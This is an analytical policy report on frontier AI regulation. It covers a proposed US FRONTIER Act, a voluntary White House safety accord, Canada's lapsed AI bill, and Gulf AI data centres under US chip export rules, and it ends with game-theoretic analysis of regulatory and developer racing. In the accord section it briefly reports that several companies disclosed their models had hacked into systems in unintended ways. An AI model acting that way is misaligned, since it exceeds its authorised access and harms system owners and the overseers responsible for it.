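The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must have a licensed body continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

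The bill also contains a legal version of what Commerce did in June. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary would have to state the grounds for each order and what the company must do to end it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

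No other federal power could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one of 12 June would then need written reasons and would be open to challenge. But a future government could still try to use export controls by citing some other danger.

Neither text was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

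The terms are also changing. The July version would have barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary that calls instead for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any rule more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state rule is more protective. If floor preemption prevails, California's and New York's laws might survive alongside a federal one.

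### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title sounds more ambitious than the contents because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). On the same day, he told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the short text. Companies that train or deploy frontier models should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including any risk of cyberattacks or biological and chemical harm. An internal team should check that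 this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the results and make sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into systems in unintended ways, after several had disclosed that theirs had done so.

The accord creates no legal duties, regulator or penalties, and it mentions laws only as something that may make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also likened it to a constitution, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

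Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. The four layers support his objection, because the auditor's findings go to the company's own board and no layer provides for sharing them with a government or the public. The accord might still have some effect, since a company that has promised an outside audit in front of the president will find it awkward to skip one, and Congress could later turn the four layers into law. However, the accord is not enforceable, whereas California's statute is, despite its thin paperwork.

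### Canada's missing law

Canada's federal government tried to regulate AI before any American state had a frontier law. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also included a new privacy law. Companies responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, publish a plain description of it, and tell the minister if it caused serious harm or was likely to. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. For the worst offences, fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

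The act would therefore have given the Canadian government an emergency power that the US government still lacked in statute four years later. But the bill also had serious weaknesses. It left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether it covered them. Critics objected to putting the new AI commissioner inside the ministry that promotes the industry. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, and in late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. A parliamentary committee was still reviewing the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill.

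The act appears to have no successor. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. That October, he held a month-long public consultation to prepare a new national strategy for 2026. A strategy can direct public money and promise legislation, but it can't impose legal obligations on developers.

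The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with its American counterpart. The institute funds and carries out research on the risks of advanced AI and works with similar bodies abroad. It has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, so it can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees.

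Canada has some power over foreign companies. Its privacy law can apply to a firm abroad that handles Canadians' data, and the federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023. Provinces regulate hospitals and schools, and the federal government decides what its own departments buy. These powers all concern use and data, so Canada could not use them to postpone a model's release in San Francisco. Its alliance with the United States did not help in June either, when the Commerce Department's order made no exception for allies.

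Cohere is only a partial alternative, because its models are weaker and its computing power has an American connection. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new data centre in Ontario, and Cohere chose CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, to operate it. Washington therefore has a claim over the site even though it is in Canada.

Dependence may also discourage Ottawa from using the powers it has. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A strict rule on frontier models would apply to many of the same firms, and some might respond by offering Canadians less. Because Canadians use AI widely, a government would have to take that risk seriously.

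Canada has no AI law because Bill C-27 failed, mainly over its own defects and a domestic political crisis rather than Canada's dependence. The bill spent two and a half years in Parliament and died two weeks before Trump returned to office. Canada could still require incident reports or published safety frameworks from any company that sells there. California already requires both from the same companies, so the extra cost to them would be small.

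### What foreigners can get from either system

The state laws immediately benefit people outside both countries by making developers' safety documents public. When deciding whether to buy a service, a health ministry in Nairobi can consult the safety framework and model reports that California requires the developer to publish. The ministry has no say in what they contain, and only American officials can fine a company whose documents are false.

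The June order is much less open to outsiders. Early access lets a trusted partner repair its systems before attackers get the same model. A foreign power company or central bank needs that head start as much as an American one, but can't look up the terms because the framework is secret. Other governments can still test a model early only if its developer invites them.

If passed, the FRONTIER Act would help foreign users only indirectly. They would benefit if an audit caught a dangerous fault, and a time limit on emergency orders would make a sudden loss of access less likely to last long. But only the developer could demand a hearing, so a hospital abroad would depend on the company to argue its case. The Act also has no provision like the one in the earlier draft of the Great American AI Act that directed federal agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on research and technical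 standards.

Canada has no frontier model to withhold, so there is little it can grant or deny foreigners. Anyone can read its safety institute's published research, and people abroad can complain to its privacy commissioner about a Canadian company that mishandles their data. A government that wants a supplier outside American jurisdiction could buy from Cohere, but it would have to accept a weaker model and check who runs the servers.

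## How did Gulf states become hosts for frontier AI?

The Gulf states had money, cheap energy and empty land, but none of them could make advanced AI chips, so they had to persuade the US government to allow exports of American ones. The United Arab Emirates has got furthest. In December 2026, builders finished the first two buildings of the Stargate UAE site, nine months after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the region. Saudi Arabia has US approval for a limited number of chips, and Qatar has money and a large investment partner.

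### Money, power, land and speed

The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). The Emirati campus accounts for 5 gigawatts of this. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has a $20 billion data-centre partnership with the investment firm Brookfield. Most of this capacity has yet to be built. The buildings the Emirates finished in December will hold 0.2 gigawatts.

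Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks the Gulf's biggest attraction is its capital. He estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion, and Gulf sovereign funds can wait decades for a return. In many of the deals, Gulf investors provide the money, so an American company can expand without risking much of its own. American technology companies also pay for projects this large at home, contrary to Soliman's claim that no other class of investor does.

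Energy in the Gulf is cheap, but at full capacity the Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Land is easier to find, and the original plan set aside 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi for the campus.

The Gulf is also close to large markets. According to Soliman's figures, a request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach a Gulf data centre and return, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for one on the US East Coast. That difference matters for a voice assistant, but much less for a reasoning model that works for half a minute before answering, and hardly at all for training.

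The Emirates gained less of an advantage from quick permits and construction than their reputation suggests. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of US policy, uses a model by two of its contributors. In the model, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre before the war with Iran took an average of about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. When mild effects of war were added (a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5% of the investment), a data centre in the Emirates earned less than one in the United States.

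Another weakness is that many specialists moved to the Emirates for work and can leave when missiles strike. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the AI specialists in the Emirates were educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

### AI law in the three states

Saudi Arabia has been writing AI policy quickly. Its Council of Ministers named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence" in March. Since then, its regulators have issued a Responsible AI Policy and a national framework for managing AI risks, and drafted an AI-First Policy and guidelines on AI cybersecurity, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). Judging by their titles, these documents seem meant more to guide organisations that use AI than to license those that develop it.

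The Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. It would create "data embassies", which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines as data centres that stand in one country but come under the legal control of another. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement so that its government records would survive an attack at home.

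The Saudi draft would extend the idea from governments to businesses through three types of hub. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that a foreign government, called a "guest country", would run a private hub by itself. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the guest country's law. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

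Kenya's health ministry could then keep patient records in Riyadh under Kenyan law, if the two governments agreed. A Kenyan court would decide who may read the records. But the law would protect only the data. Washington would keep its power over the chips in the building and over any American model the ministry used to read the records, and Saudi Arabia would keep physical control of the land and electricity supply.

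Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) calls the framework revolutionary, but foreign customers cannot rely on it yet because it is not in use. The consultation closed in May 2025. The draft was still under review a year later, according to a June 2026 blog post, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*.

In the Emirates and Qatar, developers must comply with data protection law and rules for particular sectors. The Emirates passed a federal data protection law in 2021. Their financial free zones have their own courts and data laws, and Dubai's zone added rules in 2023 for personal data that autonomous systems process. Qatar has had a data privacy law since 2016, and its central bank issued AI rules for financial firms in 2024. Unlike California's law, none of these measures requires a developer to publish a safety framework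 for a frontier model.

Digital Watch's *Rapid AI growth tests regulation in the Gulf* attributes gaps in Gulf regulation partly to the rush for foreign capital, which makes it harder for regulators to impose strict rules, but it gives no example of a Gulf government dropping a rule to please an investor. US conditions on chips have probably affected Gulf data centres more than local AI law has.

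### The diffusion rule and the deals of May 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. From 13 January 2025 it required a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, although companies had until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Covington. Close allies received broad exceptions. The Emirates and most other countries faced strict limits on how many chips they could buy and conditions on their use, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

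The diffusion rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, as President Trump began a tour of the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. But the department did not complete the legal steps. When Covington reviewed the rule's status after July 2026, it was still in the regulations and nothing had replaced it.

After this decision, the administration was willing to discuss very large chip sales, but Gulf companies still did not have free access to chips. Older controls required a licence for advanced chips going to countries on a US list concerned with missile technology, which included the Emirates, and Saudi buyers needed approval too.

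During the tour, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States and names G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as the consortium's leader. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase, also involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank.

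A preliminary agreement would have let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year. Lawfare reports that G42 was to get 20% of them, or about 100,000, and that the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the country. In Saudi Arabia, Humain advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years, but neither figure was an amount licensed for export.

### The November 2025 approvals

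The first large licences came six months later. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of chips to G42 and Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) and the department's press release, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both leave it unclear whether each company could buy that many or the two had to share the total.

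The limit was 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, or 70,000 in total. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the limit applied to "each" company, based on an emailed statement from the Commerce Department. Hawkins reported the same in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

Each allocation was small compared with the plans. The Middle East Institute estimated in a January 2026 memo that one gigawatt needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. Just Security puts the figure at 100 megawatts. G42 had permission for about a third of the chips it had hoped to receive each year.

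Deliveries were slow as well. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026, according to Just Security, which attributes the delay to disputes within the US government. The State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the Emirates, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's ties to China.

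### The July 2026 rule

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule in the Federal Register that removed most of these obstacles for a list of approved buyers in the Emirates. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), had taken effect four days earlier. It moved the Emirates off the missile-technology list and into Country Group A:5, which consists mainly of long-standing US allies. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

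Some press reports gave the impression that anyone in the Emirates could now buy the chips freely. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review correct this, since Washington still has to approve each recipient by name. The exemption depends on who receives the chips and who uses them:

| Recipient in the Emirates | Individual licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
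| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Needed, but Commerce intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Needed, unless Commerce adds them to the list |

The rule's list of American companies omits Anthropic without explanation. Any company can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

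The legal basis for controlling unlisted buyers in the Emirates is odd. The licence requirement that the department was enforcing would have stopped applying to the Emirates once they left the missile-technology list, so the department fell back on the worldwide requirement in the diffusion rule, which it had told its officials to ignore 14 months earlier. It now enforces that requirement against unlisted buyers in the Emirates but not against buyers in most other countries. A future administration could enforce it more widely without writing a new rule.

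Just Security argues that the change concedes too much. According to its analysis, the earlier licences limited Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres, and those limits disappear when a buyer no longer needs a licence. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet instead of importing one.

Covington explains that an exporter may still need a licence if it knows that a buyer will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This leaves a wide gap, because the restriction would not obviously cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model, and an exporter may not know what a data centre's customers are doing.

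Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 is one of the two Emirati firms on the list, so he has an interest in defending the rule.

### What the Emirates promised, and what is still secret

The United Arab Emirates has made promises about China, investment, security and the ownership of G42. It agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

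It is unclear how far the Emirates have kept their promise on China. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) cites a research institute's finding that the country cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. Yet Lawfare pointed out in 2025 that Abu Dhabi's platform for government services ran on the cloud of Tencent, a Chinese company. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance in 2024, but the buyer was another investment vehicle controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun.

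The Emirates have pledged to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) lists data centres, energy systems, chip manufacturing and critical minerals among the targets. The Commerce Department reportedly released the November chips only after pressing the Emirates to honour their pledges.

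The security conditions are mostly secret. In November 2025 the department made both companies' approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, and Hawkins's sources refused to describe them. The Middle East Institute asked for them to be published, partly so that other chip buyers would know what to prepare for. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of a site's defences would help thieves, but that does not explain why the public can't know whether the conditions include outside inspections, limits on foreign customers or rules for storing model weights.

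The July rule made this harder to judge because it let G42 buy chips without the licences that had carried the conditions. Just Security found no sign of new Emirati security commitments in exchange. The department cites the Emirates' existing export controls and an American export control officer stationed there, who works with local authorities to detect smuggling. That officer alone can do little to check who is using hundreds of thousands of chips remotely.

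Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. This is the only promise with a public deadline. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they lose their automatic approval and must apply again. In July, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan based on Wall Street Journal reporting, said that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. The rule does not specify how large a share American investors would have to own, or whether Sheikh Tahnoun could keep control.

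Private business ties add to the suspicion around these deals. Just Security notes that before the November approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family started with the family of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, and the administration gives other reasons for favouring the Emirates, including trade and their support in the war with Iran. But the connection gives the incoming Democratic majority in the House a reason to investigate.

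### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war began in February 2026 when the United States and Israel struck Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host US forces, and on 1 March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Some accounts date the attack to 2 March because Amazon publicly blamed drones that day, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

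The attack defeated the main protection that cloud companies rely on. Amazon divides each region into at least three physically separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that firefighting caused further water damage and that Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. A bank or ministry that had to keep its data inside the Emirates could not easily follow that advice.

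Reuters reported a second incident in Bahrain in late March, although w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found that Amazon's status page did not list a new event. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres there again. The company's services in the region were still disrupted in September, more than six months after the first attack.

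Soliman argues that Iran failed to scare investors away, and he cites the Gulf's air defences as a reason for confidence. By 6 May they had stopped about 93% of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of 5,208 drones. But the other 403 hit, and a few of them were enough to take most of one country's Amazon cloud region offline.

### Stargate UAE after the war began

In April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE in a military video that included a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was also a target. The Straits Times reports that, besides dispersing the later phases, officials considered putting some buildings underground, storing the most sensitive military data inside mountains, and using interceptors and jamming equipment for protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned.

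The partners kept their original plan for the first phase, which was to bring 200 megawatts online in 2026. On 8 December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had completed the two buildings for that capacity and was starting commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before normal service. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

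The building shell for the first 200 megawatts is finished, but nobody has reported that the site is running. With three weeks of the year left, the project could narrowly meet its target or miss it by a few months. Either would be fast for construction in a war zone. But 96% of the planned 5 gigawatts would remain to be built, and insurance and defences now cost more than expected in 2025.

### Does hosting give the Gulf influence?

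The July rule is good evidence that the Emirates have bargaining power. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for such a change for years, but earlier administrations had refused because they feared leaks to China. Abu Dhabi succeeded by offering investment and support against Iran, both of which Washington wanted. Just Security expects the new status to give the Emirates more influence over American AI policy, and expects Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment.

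A working Stargate UAE would increase that influence. Once OpenAI and Oracle depend on billions of dollars' worth of equipment in Abu Dhabi, any US order that closed the site would hurt American companies too. The Emirates could also become a supplier to poorer countries. Their AI minister has described the goal as providing solutions for countries that cannot develop their own, although the plan was set back in May when a $1 billion data-centre project in Kenya fell through. Emirati investors can also buy into other countries' AI industries, as MGX has done by investing in a Paris data centre with Mistral as its main tenant.

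But the legal terms leave most of the power with the US government. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment, so the Commerce Department could remove a company from the approved list as abruptly as it added the company. Emirati leaders have also chosen to become more dependent on the United States. In May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

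If Washington withdrew its approval, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. G42 could still run K2 Horizon, the Emirati open-weight model, and any other model whose weights it had. But new chips would stop arriving, and the existing ones would fall behind within a few years. OpenAI might also have to cut off its hosted models, as Anthropic did in June. The Emirates could seize the buildings, but that would not let them replace the chips or update the models.

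The Emirates therefore have influence over the price and terms of their own access, and perhaps over which other countries are served from their territory. They have little influence over how American frontier models are built, tested or released. Saudi Arabia has less bargaining power on chips because Humain still needs individual licences. Qatar needs them too.

The ownership of G42, the company at the centre of the Emirates' AI plans, will test how much independence the country can keep. After 6 April 2027, G42 will either be American or have to ask the US Commerce Department for permission again.

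## Do these countries lower their standards to attract AI developers?

The United States, Canada and the Gulf states compete hard for data centres, but there is little evidence that they weaken AI safety rules to take developers from one another. Companies have threatened to leave California over proposed laws, and some of those bills failed or were reintroduced in weaker form. However, no frontier developer is known to have moved because of a safety rule. In 2026 the United States, which has the most developers to lose, became stricter.

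A race to the bottom can be hard to see because a government that fears losing investment might pass a new law but make it weaker than its voters want. Economists and lawyers have argued about such races since the 1950s, mostly in local services, company law and pollution.

### Suburbs, Delaware and California

Competition between governments can be good for people. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) compared choosing a suburb to shopping. A family might choose a town for its schools, or a golfer for its municipal course. People reveal what they want from government by moving, whereas taxpayers who are asked what they want have a reason to understate it and let others pay.

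The model assumes that people can move freely and know what each town offers, that there are many towns, and that no town's services help or harm its neighbours. Tiebout knew the last assumption was unrealistic. A town gains if the next one sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if the next one has poor policing. Where such effects are large, he thought some merging of local governments might be justified. Frontier AI has very large effects across borders, only a few countries host it, and the patients and bank customers who depend on it can't move to the country that writes the rules.

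Delaware is the usual example of harmful regulatory competition. An American company can register in any state and do business in all the others, so states can earn fees by writing company law that managers like. Ahdieh (2012) describes the debate that followed Delaware's success. William Cary argued in 1974 that states had joined a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders from managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that state law gave shareholders what they wanted, and that competition produced a "race to the top". Delaware may be a special case, because according to Romano, a Yale law professor, other federal systems have nothing similar. Even in the United States, most public companies that don't choose Delaware stay registered in their home state.

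A company can adopt Delaware's law with some paperwork, without moving its staff or customers. An AI developer can't so easily escape a safety law that applies to everyone who sells in a state. Winter's defence also works better for company law than for AI, because shareholders who dislike a company's legal home can sell their shares, while people abroad who face a higher risk of cyberattack have no similar way to avoid it.

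The political scientist David Vogel identified an opposite pattern, the "California effect". According to Vogel and Kagan's *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002), companies that export to a large, rich and strict market have to meet its standards. They then want the same standards at home, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two and because the rules burden competitors who have not adapted. The effect can fail if the large market has weak rules, or if complying with strict rules costs more than a single standard saves.

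Evidence for the California effect is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that exported cars to markets with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined how much industries in American states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

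The evidence for a race to the bottom in pollution rules is weaker still. Frankel (2003), in *The Environment and Globalization*, found little statistical evidence that trade causes one. Vogel and Kagan report that studies of where companies locate, both between countries and between American states, all found that environmental rules had little influence. One explanation is that compliance costs most companies fairly little. Another is that people who live near a polluting factory put pressure on it even when their government does not. Local pressure is a weaker protection against dangerous AI, since many of the people a model could harm live far from its developer.

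Vogel and Kagan also concede that rising standards do not rule out a "political drag effect". Governments may be reluctant to go as far as their citizens want because they fear losing business, even if that fear is mistaken.

### A game with two hosts and an outsider

A simple game shows when hosts would undercut each other. Two countries, A and B, compete for AI investment worth 10, while a third country, C, hosts nothing. Each host chooses strict or light safety rules. If both choose the same rules, each gets 5. If only one chooses light rules, it gets 8 and the strict host gets 2. Each host with light rules also causes a harm of 2 to every country, including itself, perhaps because a poorly tested model makes cyberattacks more likely.

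| Rules | If a lone light host gets 8 | If a lone light host gets 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | A 5, B 5, C 0 | A 5, B 5, C 0 |
| A light, B strict | A 6, B 0, C −2 | A 4, B 2, C −2 |
| Both light | A 1, B 1, C −4 | A 1, B 1, C −4 |

If B chooses strict rules, A gets 5 with strict rules and 6 with light ones (8 minus 2). If B chooses light rules, A gets 0 with strict rules (2 minus 2) and 1 with light ones (5 minus 4). Light rules are better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both hosts therefore choose light rules and get 1 each, instead of the 5 each would get if both were strict. C, which has no say in either decision, loses 4.

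Now suppose investment is less mobile, so that when only one host has light rules, it attracts 6 and the strict host attracts 4. If B is strict, switching to light rules would lower A's payoff from 5 to 4. If B is light, A's payoff is 2 with strict rules and 1 with light rules. Each host now does better with strict rules whatever the other chooses, and C loses nothing.

More generally, let *m* be the investment a host gains by undercutting the other, and *h* the harm it suffers from its own light rules. A host benefits from light rules when *m* is greater than *h*. In the first version *m* is 3, in the second it is 1, and *h* is 2 in both.

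The harm to C does not enter that comparison. If light rules hurt only C, *h* is zero and even a tiny gain in investment makes them worthwhile to a host. The hosts would also have no reason to agree on strict rules, since they would get 5 each with or without an agreement. But when light rules hurt the hosts too, as in the table, an agreement between A and B would raise each of them from 1 to 5 and protect C as a side effect.

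The game is crude because it fixes total investment, leaves out the price of electricity and assumes that strict rules never attract anyone. It is still useful because it identifies two quantities to look for in the evidence: how much investment moves because of safety rules, and how much of the harm host countries bear themselves.

### Companies as players

In this game, host countries simply receive investment, whereas real companies bargain with them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies comply with the rules or evade them, and the government then either enforces them more firmly or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

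Governments face a trade-off when several countries regulate AI at the same time. If they tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit the gaps, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. If each government insists on its own rules everywhere, companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets, and everyone loses economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to assert their independence on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate in small groups of similar states. They think a global standard or a Brussels effect is unlikely in the near future.

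They also warn that companies can play governments off against each other until regulators serve business more than the public. Their examples are technology companies' influence over Ireland's privacy regulator and, in part, Mistral's influence over European AI policy. A company can benefit this way without moving, as long as the government believes it might move.

Later events have weakened one of their interpretations. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in January 2025, and that year they took it as a signal that the United States would use light regulation to attract companies. A year later his administration was holding back models made by two of the country's leading developers.

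Governments may also loosen rules because they fear losing a technological race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. He cites Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI and Google, which described AI policy as part of a contest with China or other countries.

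Abiri gives three reasons to reject the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should loosen its AI rules to gain a lead and become safer. Leads in AI do not last. For example, the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Clear rules can also help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. Finally, weaker safeguards make a country less safe, because they spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons to its enemies and may later lead to AI systems that nobody can control.

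Abiri thinks governments are playing the second version of the game but mistake it for the first, because they overestimate what they gain by undercutting rivals and underestimate the harm to themselves. If he is right, a country should keep strict rules even when its rivals don't, and no treaty is necessary. His title, however, suggests the first version, a worse situation in which countries are trapped unless they act together.

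Abiri's first two assumptions are open to challenge. A lead of a few months can be valuable, and the US early-access scheme is based on the assumption that even 30 days would help defenders repair critical systems. His evidence that regulation encourages innovation comes largely from environmental policy, where a review he cites found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is better support for the claim that rules do little economic harm than for the claim that they attract investment. Abiri also mentions scholars, including Paul Scharre and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dispute that AI development is an arms race at all, but he accepts the premise for the sake of argument.

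### When developers race each other

Developers might still go too fast even if every government had the same rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. The company that arrives first is likely to win the largest share of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three. Each company gets the full advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

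The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to about 4%. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit disappears. Adding companies makes each of them race harder, provided the total danger at a given research share stays the same.

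These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He also set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research, so his finding that the contest matters most partly follows from that choice. If the 18-month period is cut to less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads companies to put half of their computing power into research. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful here, because a country that slows only its own developers has a similar problem. Gan applies this comparison to the White House accord of September 2026, which in his model does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

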